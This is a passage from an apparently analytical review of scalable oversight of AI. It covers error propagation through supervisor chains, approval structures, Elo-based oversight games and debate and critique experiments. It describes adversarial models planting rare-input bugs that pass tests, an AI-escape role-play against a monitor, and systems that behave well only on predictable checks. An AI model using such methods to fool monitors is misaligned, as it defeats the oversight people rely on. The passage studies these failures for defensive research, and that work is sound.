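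An overseer may also reach an overall verdict without going through the steps. For example, running a program on test cases takes about as much skill for a long program as for a short one. Some mistakes in the middle of a program have no effect on the result. Errors on different steps may not be independent. A reviewer who misunderstands one library may misjudge all twenty steps that use it. At the same average accuracy, clustered errors leave more reports free of mistakes, so full matches become more common.

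### Verdicts passed up a chain

So far, both overseers have looked at the work. In a chain of command, the higher levels often see only what the level below reports. Suppose a level 1 overseer judges a program, and every level after that passes on the verdict it received but flips it by mistake with probability e. The top verdict matches the original one if the number of flips is even. After n such levels, the probability of this is

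(1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2

With e = 0.1, the top level agrees with the bottom level 75.6% of the time after three levels, 66.4% after five, and 55.4% after ten, which is little better than the 50% expected by chance. Yet each level agrees with the one directly below it 90% of the time, so an audit that compared only neighboring levels would not reveal the drift.

Two errors cancel out when the message is only a yes or no, but they rarely do in a detailed message, because later levels are unlikely to restore a detail that an earlier one garbled. If each level passes on 90% of the details it receives, 73% survive three levels and 59% survive five.

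Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, built a theory of the firm on this kind of decay, which he called control loss. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote his argument at length. Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. A firm with n levels has n − 1 links, so if this fraction is c at every link, the overall control loss is 1 − cⁿ⁻¹. The fraction can also differ between links. If 90% of the top manager's instructions reach the middle manager intact and 95% of those reach the worker, 85.5% get through.

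Williamson took his evidence from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's version, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. Bartlett noted that participants could be quite satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

Firms accept control loss because extra levels let one person direct more people. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) sets out the trade-off. If each manager supervises s people, one more level multiplies the number of production workers by s but output by only cs. Beyond some number of levels, the extra output no longer covers the extra wages. Suppose s is 10, pay rises by half at each level, and a worker's wage is a third of what the worker could produce under perfect control. With these invented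 numbers, Williamson's model gives an optimum of nine levels if c is 0.9 and five if c is 0.8, so a modest improvement at each link makes a much taller hierarchy worthwhile.

The same trade-off applies to a person who supervises AI agents through other agents. If each supervisor has ten subordinates, three links are enough to reach 1,000 agents, but at c = 0.9 only 73% of the person's intentions reach them. Wider spans would need fewer links but leave each supervisor less time per subordinate.

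Mookherjee points out that Williamson's model takes c as given and does not explain where the losses come from. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz tried to explain them in 1978 with a model in which supervisors also shirk unless someone supervises them. They concluded that the number of levels doesn't limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is checking on them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this conclusion and cite a mathematical refutation from 1981.

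Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also extended Williamson's model over time. In their simulation, a boss with incomplete information asks less relevant questions, gets less useful answers, and then gives worse instructions. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each, and in the other two when they ran the simulation for longer. The mechanism is plausible for AI oversight, since an overseer who has misunderstood a program will ask the wrong questions about it. But the collapse depends on a modeling choice. In an earlier version, the quality of answers was proportional to the quality of questions, and control varied without collapsing. The collapse appeared once they raised that relationship to the power of 1.2.

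All of these models assume that nobody repairs the losses. An overseer who can open the original work may be able to repair them, which is one reason OpenAI's code reviewer did better with access to the whole repository.

### Approval in series and in parallel

Extra levels have the opposite effect when each one examines the work afresh. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) modeled organizations deciding which projects to accept. Each decision maker accepts a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability, p₂, and tells the others only the verdict. Write p for whichever probability applies. In a "hierarchy" of two, both have to approve a project, which happens with probability p². In a "polyarchy" of two, one approval is enough, so the probability of acceptance is p(2 − p).

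Sah and Stiglitz also considered committees and mixtures of the two forms. The table applies their formulas to code review, for reviewers who approve 90% of sound programs and 20% of faulty ones.

| Arrangement | Sound programs approved | Faulty programs approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 81% | 4% |
| Two reviewers, either can approve | 99% | 36% |
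| Three reviewers, two must approve | 97% | 10% |
| Two pairs; both members of either pair must approve | 96% | 8% |
| The same structure with each reviewer replaced by two such pairs (16 reviewers) | 99.5% | 1.2% |

Requiring both approvals stops most faulty programs but also blocks more sound ones. Mixed structures can improve both figures at once. Sah and Stiglitz showed that repeating this mixing often enough would make screening perfect, however fallible the reviewers, as long as they do better than chance; only the cost prevents it. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988), they later worked out the best sizes for these organizations when each evaluation has a cost.

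Whether to require a second approval depends on what should happen when the reviewers split. Let α be the share of programs that are sound, x₁ the gain from accepting a sound program and x₂ the loss from accepting a faulty one. Requiring both approvals is better than accepting either one if

α·x₁·p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − α)·x₂·p₂(1 − p₂)

The two sides measure what the organization stands to gain and lose by accepting split cases. If 90% of programs are sound, both reviewers in the table should have to approve a program when the loss from a faulty one would be more than about five times the gain from a sound one. Many changes to a bank's login system would meet this condition, but few changes to the color of a button would.

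The second review can change the outcome only when the reviewers disagree, which these two do on 18% of sound programs and 32% of faulty ones. If they always agreed, the organization could save the cost of the second review.

Sah and Stiglitz's formulas treat the reviewers' errors as independent, and much of the benefit of requiring two approvals disappears if the errors are strongly correlated. If each reviewer approves 20% of faulty programs, requiring two approvals lets through 4% when the errors are independent, but 16.8% when they have a correlation of 0.8. Errors by two copies of one model could easily be this correlated. The formulas also leave out cases where the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and defers to it.

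### When supervisors need incentives

Unlike these models, in which reviewers always try their best, *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) adapts an economic model in which workers and supervisors make an effort only if the reward justifies it. A designer hires n AI agents and rewards them according to a noisy measure of their total output. The noise has variance G(n)σ², where σ² is the basic uncertainty of measurement and G(n) grows faster than the size of the team. A supervising agent can devote resources m to monitoring, which reduces the variance to G(n)σ²/m. The designer can't observe m, so the supervisor's reward also has to depend on the team's measured output.

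This adds a second incentive problem. The supervisor monitors because noise makes its pay unpredictable, and the designer has to compensate the supervisor for the effort and the remaining risk. For a team of fixed size, Ray finds that a supervisor is worth hiring when σ² is moderate, because a simple automatic monitor is good enough when σ² is low and motivating the supervisor costs too much when it is high.

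When measurement gets noisier, the designer in Ray's model mainly shrinks the team. If G(n) is proportional to n², doubling the standard deviation σ cuts the best size for a supervised team to a quarter but leaves the best reward per unit of measured output unchanged. The model therefore suggests using small teams for work that is hard to measure.

Ray's result assumes, without testing it, that the variance of the noise grows faster than the number of agents. If each agent contributed independent noise, the variance would grow only in proportion to their number. Faster growth means that coordination between agents makes their work disproportionately hard to judge, which is plausible for agents editing one program but less so for agents answering separate customers. It is also unclear how well current AI agents fit a model of risk-averse workers who weigh effort against pay.

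### The cost of reaching agreement

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much overseers who disagree may need to communicate before they agree. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as helpfulness, honesty or privacy. A task has D possible states, and each objective gives every state a score between 0 and 1. The agents agree when, with probability greater than 1 − δ, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε on every objective.

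Nayebi gives the agents every advantage. They are rational and honest, have unlimited computing power and hear each other perfectly. But they may start with different beliefs about which states are likely. For some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of reaching agreement then requires at least on the order of

M·N²·log(1/ε) bits

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and that developers should settle on a small set of objectives that people can agree on.

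This minimum is tiny for a small group. If the constant factor omitted from the formula were 1, ten agents with 100 objectives and a tolerance of 0.01 would need to exchange at least about 66,000 bits, roughly the amount of text in a three-page document. The bound becomes a practical barrier only with an enormous number of objectives or agents.

The number of states matters more. For a class of methods in which the agents first work out a common set of starting beliefs and each message shifts beliefs only gradually, the minimum number of messages rises to the order of M·N²·(D·ν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are. A task with 100 independent yes-or-no features has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. No group could exchange that many messages, so rational overseers of such a task could, in the worst case, fail to agree in any practical amount of time.

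Many of these messages are needed because the agents start with different beliefs. The first version of *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) contrasts this with a 2005 result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which two agents who start with the same beliefs need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about 1,000. Training overseers on the same guidelines and examples might therefore let them agree with far fewer messages, though they would also share any errors in the guidelines.

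Nayebi's guarantee is weaker for agents with limited computing power, because the running time it guarantees grows exponentially with D. Even for two agents who share their starting beliefs and accept very loose agreement, the formula gives a number of computations far larger than the number of atoms in the universe. This is an upper bound for one protocol, so the agents may need less computation than the formula gives.

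Nayebi also proves that agents who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling may need a number of samples inversely proportional to the difference between those beliefs. If they differ only about one rare state, they will probably take a long time to find out. Similarly, an overseer who checks random cases needs about 3,000 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing an event that occurs once in 1,000 cases, and about 3 million for an event that occurs once in a million. Nayebi advises concentrating oversight on the cases where mistakes would be most dangerous instead of trying to cover all cases evenly.

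### Towers of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes a more sweeping argument that starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. Roughly, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

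No algorithm can tell whether a program is safe for every possible program. For any program A, we can write a program B that runs A and then deletes all the user's files if A finishes. B is safe exactly when A runs forever. An algorithm that could always tell whether B is safe could therefore tell whether A ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

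Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to AI systems that modify themselves. Under certain conditions on how a system changes, no general algorithm can decide whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next modification. The proof treats "stays safe after the change" as a property of a program's behavior, so that the theorem applies to it.

The next step is a tower of supervisors. M₀ is the system to control, M₁ supervises M₀, M₂ supervises M₁, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that each supervisor faces a dilemma:

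- If a supervisor is weaker than the system it supervises, it can inspect only part of that system's behavior. A modification can then break the safety property in the part it doesn't see.
- If a supervisor is strong enough to represent all of that behavior, it must be able to run any computation, just like the system below. No general algorithm can then decide whether the supervisor will keep working correctly as it modifies itself.

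Each added supervisor also needs to be certified, so however many levels there are, the certificate for M₀ depends on a top supervisor that nobody has certified.

The argument depends on several strong assumptions, including that supervisors modify themselves in ways that can break the safety property. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a strong supervisor must be able to run any computation, but that doesn't mean it must rewrite itself. A developer can freeze the supervising model and replace it only after testing the new version. A frozen supervisor may still be hard to verify, but the theorem about self-modification doesn't apply to it.

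The theorem also rules out only a general method that works for every system and never errs, which doesn't make any particular system impossible to verify. Programmers prove individual programs correct, often by writing them in a form that makes the proof easy. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that a single fixed, finite system is decidable by exhaustive search, though the search may take impossibly long. He also accepts that only empirical work can show whether a real system ever falls into the gap that the theorems leave.

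A weak checker can sometimes verify a strong system if the strong system does most of the work needed for verification. In proof-carrying code, a program must come with a formal proof that it is safe, and a simple checker confirms each step. Gumbau Mezquita considers this a trade-off, because the checker will reject some safe actions whose proofs are too long. This is a real drawback, but people already accept similar ones from many safety rules.

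### Probabilistic checks

In practice, overseers try to make failures rare instead of seeking certainty. Gumbau Mezquita also has a result about this approach, which shows that for any checker that examines a finite set of cases at each stage, there is a sequence of systems that pass every check but are unsafe throughout. In the proof, each system is designed to behave well on exactly the cases the checker will examine and badly on all others.

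This works because the cases are predictable. If the overseer picks cases at random after the system is fixed, a system that misbehaves on nearly all of them will almost certainly fail the first check. More generally, if a system misbehaves on a fraction f of cases, n random checks catch it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a system misbehaves in 1% of cases, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one of those cases. The overseer has to recognize misbehavior in the cases it checks, but doesn't need to be as capable as the system or understand how the system works.

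Random checks are much less likely to catch rare failures. If the system misbehaves on one case in a million, 300 checks will catch it only about 0.03% of the time. A system that can tell when someone is testing it could also behave well on all 300. A passed test applies only to the version tested, so developers must retest after each change.

If layers of review make independent errors, their miss rates multiply, so three layers that each miss 10% of faults together miss 0.1%. But suppose no layer can detect 5% of faults, perhaps because all the overseers learned from the same data, and each layer independently misses 10% of the rest. Three layers then miss about 5.1% of faults, and adding more layers can't reduce that below 5%.

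## Games in which weaker models oversee stronger ones

The calculations so far take each overseer's error rate as given, but in practice the rate depends partly on how capable the overseer is compared with the system it oversees. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having language models play four games, with one side as overseer and the other as adversary. They used the results to estimate how capable a system a chain of overseers could oversee, and how many steps the chain should have.

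### Elo scores for overseers and adversaries

Chess federations use Elo scores to compare players. The difference between two players' scores predicts how often each will win. If an overseer has a score of E_G and an adversary a score of E_H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The letters stand for "Guard" and "Houdini", Engels and colleagues' names for the overseer and the adversary. An overseer wins half its games against an adversary with the same score, 76% if it leads by 200 points, and 91% if it leads by 400. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 100 points to every score would not change the win rates.

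Each model has two scores in each game, one as overseer and one as adversary, because a model may be better at spotting deception than at deceiving, or the reverse. Every overseer played every adversary many times, and the researchers chose the scores that best fit the win rates.

Engels and colleagues measured general capability with a third score, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. A gap of 400 points means people prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times as often as the weaker one's. A model can also gain points by writing in a style people like, which the researchers suspect explains a few outliers in their data.

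### How skill at a game depends on general capability

Engels and colleagues expected skill at any game to follow the same curve. Below some level of general capability, a player can't even follow the rules, and its score stays low. Then the score rises, roughly in a straight line. Once play is close to perfect, more capability doesn't help, and the score levels off. A toddler at a chessboard is on the first flat part, and two experts playing tic-tac-toe are on the second. If g is general capability, the score is

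- E₁ when g is below g₁
- E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E₂ when g is above g₂

The slope α is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point it gains in general capability. With a slope of 0.5, a model that gains 100 points in general capability gains 50 in the game.

The first test used a counting game unrelated to oversight. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played each other. The scores followed the expected curve. Weak models' programs often broke the rules, stronger models' programs played increasingly well, and the strongest models' programs all used the winning strategy. At that level, first players scored higher than second players,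 as expected given their advantage.

For each game and role, the researchers compared a straight line with lines that level off at the bottom, the top or both ends, and chose between them using a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters. The oversight games therefore didn't have to show all three parts of the curve.

As overseers and adversaries both become more capable, the side with the steeper slope gains ground. Even overseers who start well ahead will lose ground if the adversary's slope is steeper.

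### The four games

The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, with 1,103 Arena points, to a version of GPT-4o with 1,377. All are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

In the party game Mafia, five players are villagers and one is secretly the Mafia. Each night the Mafia player eliminates a villager, and each day the survivors talk and then vote someone out. The villagers, played by the overseer model, win if they vote out the Mafia player and lose once only one of them is left. Scores in both roles rose with general capability, but more steeply for the villagers, so capability helped detection more than deception. Engels and colleagues caution that the slopes might change with other line-ups, such as two Mafia players who could collude.

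The debate game lasted three rounds, with the judge as overseer and the two debaters as adversaries. The set-up follows *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024), which found that stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate. Engels and colleagues used 20 questions from each of four collections. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the judges' scores rose with capability and the debaters' stayed roughly constant. Two other collections gave similar results, though one was very noisy, and on the fourth both sets of scores were mostly flat.

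Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge can cope with very persuasive debaters. But one of the two debaters always defends the correct answer, and a more capable model presumably defends it better too. A flat line could mean that better arguments for the correct answer offset better arguments for the wrong one. The result doesn't show how a judge would fare against a strong model that lies unopposed, or against two debaters who cooperate to mislead the judge.

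In the code game, the adversary alters a working program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong result on some rare input. The overseer reads the program five times and gives a majority verdict on whether someone has tampered with it. The researchers used 225 programs that solve competition problems. Overseers had a clear advantage, and even the strongest adversaries won barely more than half their games against the weakest overseers. But more capable models were much better adversaries and only slightly better overseers.

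That combination worries Engels and colleagues, but one of their results makes it less alarming. More capable adversaries won more often because they more often produced an altered program that met the rules of the game. When a program did meet the rules, overseers were no more likely to miss a stronger model's change than a weaker model's. An adversary that already produces valid programs every time can't improve further in this way, so the steep rise may not continue.

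The code game is also easier for overseers than real code review. Each program fits in a single file, and the game has no penalty for false alarms. An overseer could win every game by calling every program suspicious, a strategy that would be useless in real code review.

The last game, Wargames, is a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitoring AI tries to contain it. Each side submits five actions per round. A third model narrates what happens, and after five rounds it decides whether the AI has escaped. Each pair of models played 50 games. Claude 3.5 Haiku was left out because it kept refusing to play. The monitors' scores rose with capability, while the adversaries' scores were mostly flat. Stricter rules made little difference to this pattern.

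Adversaries won many of these games, but Engels and colleagues warn against reading much into that, because describing an escape is very different from carrying one out. The narrator was always Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the result also depends on what one fairly weak model accepts as believable. The other three games have an objective ground truth.

### From one step to several

Suppose a ladder of models (nested scalable oversight) has n equal steps, and the final model is G points more capable than the first overseer. Every step has to succeed, so the probability that the whole ladder works is the product

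P(n) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Adding steps makes each step smaller and therefore easier, but also adds more chances to fail. The best number of levels depends on which effect is larger.

This in turn depends on the gap in the game itself, D, which is the final model's score as an adversary minus the first overseer's score as an overseer. If both slopes are 1, the adversary's lead is the same at every step, D − G + G/n, and the formula becomes

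P(n) = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n)

The table shows what happens when the general gap, G, is 400 points and D is either 0 or 400.

| Steps | D = 0: each step succeeds | D = 0: all succeed | D = 400: each step succeeds | D = 400: all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 57.7% | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 55.7% | 31.7% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 84.9% | 52.0% | 36.0% | 1.7% |

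When D is 0, the game favors the overseer. The final model is 400 points more capable than the first overseer but only an even match for it, so an overseer would have a 400-point lead against an adversary as capable as itself. Splitting the 400-point gap into two steps gives each overseer a 200-point lead. Each then wins 76% of the time, and both steps succeed about 57.7% of the time. Adding a third step raises the success rate per step to only 82.3%, which doesn't make up for the extra chance of failure. Even with tiny steps, an overseer could never win more than 91% of the time at each step.

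When D is 400, an overseer and an equally capable adversary are evenly matched. Smaller steps still improve each overseer's chance of success, but no step can succeed more than half the time. Two steps with a 24% chance each both succeed only about 5.8% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt with a 9.1% chance.

Two steps of oversight succeed more often than one only if the square of the success rate over half the gap is higher than the success rate over the whole gap. With slopes of 1 and a general gap of 400 points, this requires an overseer to beat an equally capable adversary more than 73% of the time. If the gap is less than about 240 points, two steps never do better than one, however much the game favors the overseer.

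For games that favor the overseer very strongly, Engels and colleagues derived a simple approximation for the best number of steps:

n* ≈ G × ln(10) / 400

This is about one step for every 174 points. A gap of 1,500 points gives 8.6 steps, and nine steps were best in the numerical results.

Counterintuitively, the model implies that oversight gets easier if G grows while D stays the same. With D at 0 and G at 800 instead of 400, oversight in five steps succeeds 88% of the time. The final model is more capable in general but no better at the game, and the models at the steps below it are much weaker adversaries than before. In most real games, D would grow along with G, so the advantage would shrink or disappear.

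All of these figures are for steps of equal size. A ladder with unequal steps might do better, so Engels and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound.

### Estimates for the four games

Engels and colleagues then extended the lines they had fitted to each game and looked for the number of steps with the best chance of success. The table gives the success rates for a final model 400 points more capable than the first overseer, from the conference version of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

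| Game | Overseer's slope | Adversary's slope | Best number of steps as the gap grows | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rising | About flat | Increases | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rising, steeper | Rising | Increases | 13.5% |
| Code | Nearly flat | Steep, from a lower start | One, then two, then one again | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rising | Mostly flat | Increases | 9.4% |

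The code game behaves differently because the advantage shifts from overseers to adversaries as capability increases. At low capability, overseers outperform equally capable adversaries, so an intermediate step can help. At high capability, adversaries outperform overseers, so each extra step adds a contest that the overseer will probably lose.

At a gap of 400 points, the success rate is 51.7% in debate and under 14% in each of the other three games. The debate result is barely better than chance, since a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Success rates fall further at larger gaps. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a study of deception in negotiations between unequal models, summarizes the results as success rates below 52%, which is correct, but only debate comes close to that figure.

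In a game of Mafia that starts at night, the villagers win 47% of the time if every vote removes a player at random. The estimate of 13.5% is far lower, which would mean either that a much stronger Mafia player talks the villagers into voting for the wrong people, or that the fitted lines don't hold when extended this far.

### What the games measured and what they left to assumption

The experiments tested one step of oversight at a time, with one model overseeing another. No model that had been overseen went on to oversee a stronger one. The researchers calculated success rates for ladders of several steps by multiplying the overseers' probabilities of winning separate games, which assumes that the result of one step does not affect the others.

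The independence assumption matters even with only two steps. If each step succeeds 76% of the time and the steps are independent, both succeed in about 58% of cases. If they tend to fail on the same occasions, both could succeed in up to 76% of cases, and if they never fail together, both succeed in only 52%. A more serious problem can arise when one step affects the next. A model that deceives its overseer at the first step becomes the trusted overseer at the second, where it may not try to catch deception by the model it oversees. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors either grow or shrink.

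The gap of 400 points is an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 points apart. To extrapolate that far, the researchers assumed that the lines continue without leveling off, and they treated slightly negative slopes as flat.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) gives a reason to distrust fits of this kind when most of the data comes from small models. Canale studies how the effort needed to keep a model safe grows with its size, N. Suppose the total effort is N^0.5 + 0.01 × N^1.5, where the first term is the effort for a problem that grows slowly and the second is for one that grows fast. When N is 1, the total grows roughly like N^0.5. By the time N reaches 10,000, it grows almost like N^1.5. A curve fitted to the small models would badly underestimate the effort needed for the large ones. Canale proves that this happens for every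 sum of this type unless all the exponents are equal.

The proof concerns effort, not Elo scores, so it doesn't show that the lines in the four games are wrong. But Canale also ran a pilot study on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found something similar in practice. For two of the risks the study measured, the effort needed grew more slowly than model size, but the gap between the two growth rates narrowed among the larger models.

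The games may also underestimate the adversary. Engels and colleagues prompted the adversaries to deceive but didn't train them to, partly because many of the models were available only through their developers. A model trained to deceive might do much better.

Even taken at face value, the results fall far short of the standards for other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues point out that American nuclear reactors must keep the frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. To fail in only one game out of 10,000, an overseer needs a lead of 1,600 points. Failures also become more likely with repeated use. If a ladder works 99% of the time, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after 69 uses.

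The games also don't measure agreement between levels. They record whether the overseer won, which in debate, for example, means that the judge chose the correct answer. In the code game, the overseer gives five verdicts on each program, but the result is the majority verdict, which doesn't show how often the five differ. The tasks don't get more complex either. The games use the gap in capability as a proxy for difficulty, on the reasoning that work by a much stronger model is hard to check. This leaves out sources of difficulty unrelated to the gap, such as vague criteria or a much longer program.

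### Debate with newer models

Several studies from 2026 cite these results. Two of them test debate with much newer models, but neither calculates Elo scores or builds a ladder.

The debate game measures only how often judges end up being right, not whether they learned the answer from the debate or already knew it. More capable models already know more of the answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore asked judges for their answers before and after the debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology.

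| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, a small model that anyone can download, went from being mostly right to doing no better than chance. Two other small models also lost accuracy, though not significantly. This fits the finding that a judge's capability matters a great deal, but also means a debate between strong models can make a weak judge less accurate than it would be without one. Enlarging a panel of AI judges from three to seven didn't significantly improve its accuracy.

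Human judges in the same study did better, going from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. The researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. The improvement is large, but the final figure is not far above 50%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines what makes a debate useful to a weaker judge. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A second copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the same judge saw only the proposer's argument for its own solution.

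The critic helped in three of five pairings, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. In those three, the judges scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

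According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps a judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held when gpt-oss-20B judged the larger gpt-oss model. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It seems to have summarized the critic's opinion without verifying it.

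These conditions complicate the picture of two straight lines. A wider gap in capability should make the adversary harder to beat, but in this study debate helped only where the critic was clearly better than the judge at the task. The judge also needs to check habitually, which its general score may not reflect. Five pairings are too few to settle this, especially since the three that benefited from debate also involved the most capable models.

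Elasky and colleagues also had judges read only the opening statements. In the pairings where the critic helped, 94% to 99% of these judges' verdicts matched those of judges who read the whole debate. Nearly all of the benefit came from a single critique rather than from the rebuttals.

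## Experiments on critiques of critiques

In the debates between newer models, a critic helped a weaker judge only if the judge checked what the critic wrote. A judge who can't check a critique could ask someone else to critique it. Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with people and models in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They start from the common observation that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A critique also has to be produced, so they conjecture that checking a critique is easier than writing it, and that the same holds at every higher level.

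If each level of critique is easier to judge than the one below it, a person who can't judge an AI's answer may still be able to judge a critique of a critique of it. But whoever critiques a critique has more to read, and may have to understand the original answer anyway.

### The protocol

Wen and colleagues used exam questions with known answers. Each question goes through four stages:

1. Two people or models answer the question independently and explain their reasoning.
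2. A first-order critic reads both answers and gives a verdict on which option is correct. The critic can reject both answers.
3. A second-order critic reads the answers and two first-order critiques, then gives a verdict.
4. A third-order critic reads all of this and two second-order critiques, then gives the final verdict.

The first-order critics are level 1 overseers, the second-order critics level 2, and the third-order critics level 3.

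One question, about a passage on traditional crafts, asked which of four options did not illustrate their value. The first respondent chose farming tools. The second chose medical pottery, because the passage mentioned only household pottery. Two critics sided with the second respondent, which left nobody defending the wrong answer. A second-order critic agreed with the two critics, adding that one of them had argued weakly against farming tools but that this didn't affect the result.

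A third-order verdict draws on six earlier pieces of writing, so it would be unfair to compare it with a single answer. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with majority votes that took the same effort, seven pieces of writing in total:

| Who votes | What they need to read first | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 7 respondents | Nothing | 7 |
| 5 first-order critics | 2 answers | 7 |
| 3 second-order critics | 2 answers, 2 critiques | 7 |
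| 1 third-order critic | 2 answers, 2 critiques, 2 second-order critiques | 7 |

A second baseline, "naive voting", simply counts the verdicts already given. It shows whether a critic does more than side with the majority.

### People checking people

In the first experiment, 32 annotators worked on 64 questions per task without outside references. On school mathematics, 66.3% of answers were correct, compared with 82.5% of first-order critiques, 90.6% of second-order critiques and 93.8% of third-order critiques. On English reading, accuracy rose from 49.1% for answers to 67.2% at the highest level.

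With only 64 questions, some of these differences could be due to chance. If the true accuracy is p, the standard error of a result from n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 64, the standard error is 6.25 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 12 points either way. The third-order critics in mathematics got 60 of 64 questions right, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 85% to 98%. They got only two more questions right than the second-order critics. The overall rise in mathematics is too large to be due to chance, and the rise in English probably is too, but the experiment can't show that the third level added anything to the second.

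Voting could also explain much of the rise. Suppose seven people answer each mathematics question independently and each is right 66.3% of the time. If everyone who is wrong picks the same option, the majority is right 82% of the time. If wrong answers are spread evenly over three options, the most common answer is right 93% of the time, about as often as the third-order critics were. For English reading, the same calculation gives 48% and 73%, and the critics' 67.2% falls within that range. Real groups usually do worse than independent voters because some questions are hard for everyone, so the critics in mathematics probably did better than a vote would have, though the case is weaker for English.

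A simple model shows what a critic has to do to improve on the work below. Suppose two independent inputs are each correct with probability a. The critic always accepts a verdict on which both inputs agree, and picks the correct one with probability s when exactly one is right. The critic is then correct with probability a² + 2a(1 − a)s, which exceeds a by

a(1 − a)(2s − 1)

A critic who picks a side at random when the inputs conflict (s = 0.5) does not improve accuracy, however many levels there are. To raise accuracy from 66.3% to 82.5%, the first-order critics in mathematics would have had to pick the right side in about 86% of conflicts. The same calculation gives 78% for the second-order critics and 68% for the third-order critics.

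These estimates are rough because two critics who have read the same answers are not independent, and the disputes that reach a higher level are probably harder. But the estimates show why rising accuracy doesn't prove the task gets easier. A higher-order critic starts from better inputs, so accuracy can keep rising even if choosing between those inputs gets harder.

### People checking AI

In the second experiment, two versions of the model Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, wrote the answers and lower-order critiques, and people evaluated only the final outputs. The questions came from school mathematics and TEM4, an exam for English majors in China. The table shows the share of correct verdicts in English, for people and for the model doing the same task.

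| Task | People, with 7B inputs | 7B model | People, with 72B inputs | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question (no inputs) | 34.4% | 52.3% | 34.4% | 65.6% |
| Critique two answers | 59.4% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| Critique two critiques | 67.2% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 68.0% |
| Critique two second-order critiques | 64.1% | – | 71.9% | – |

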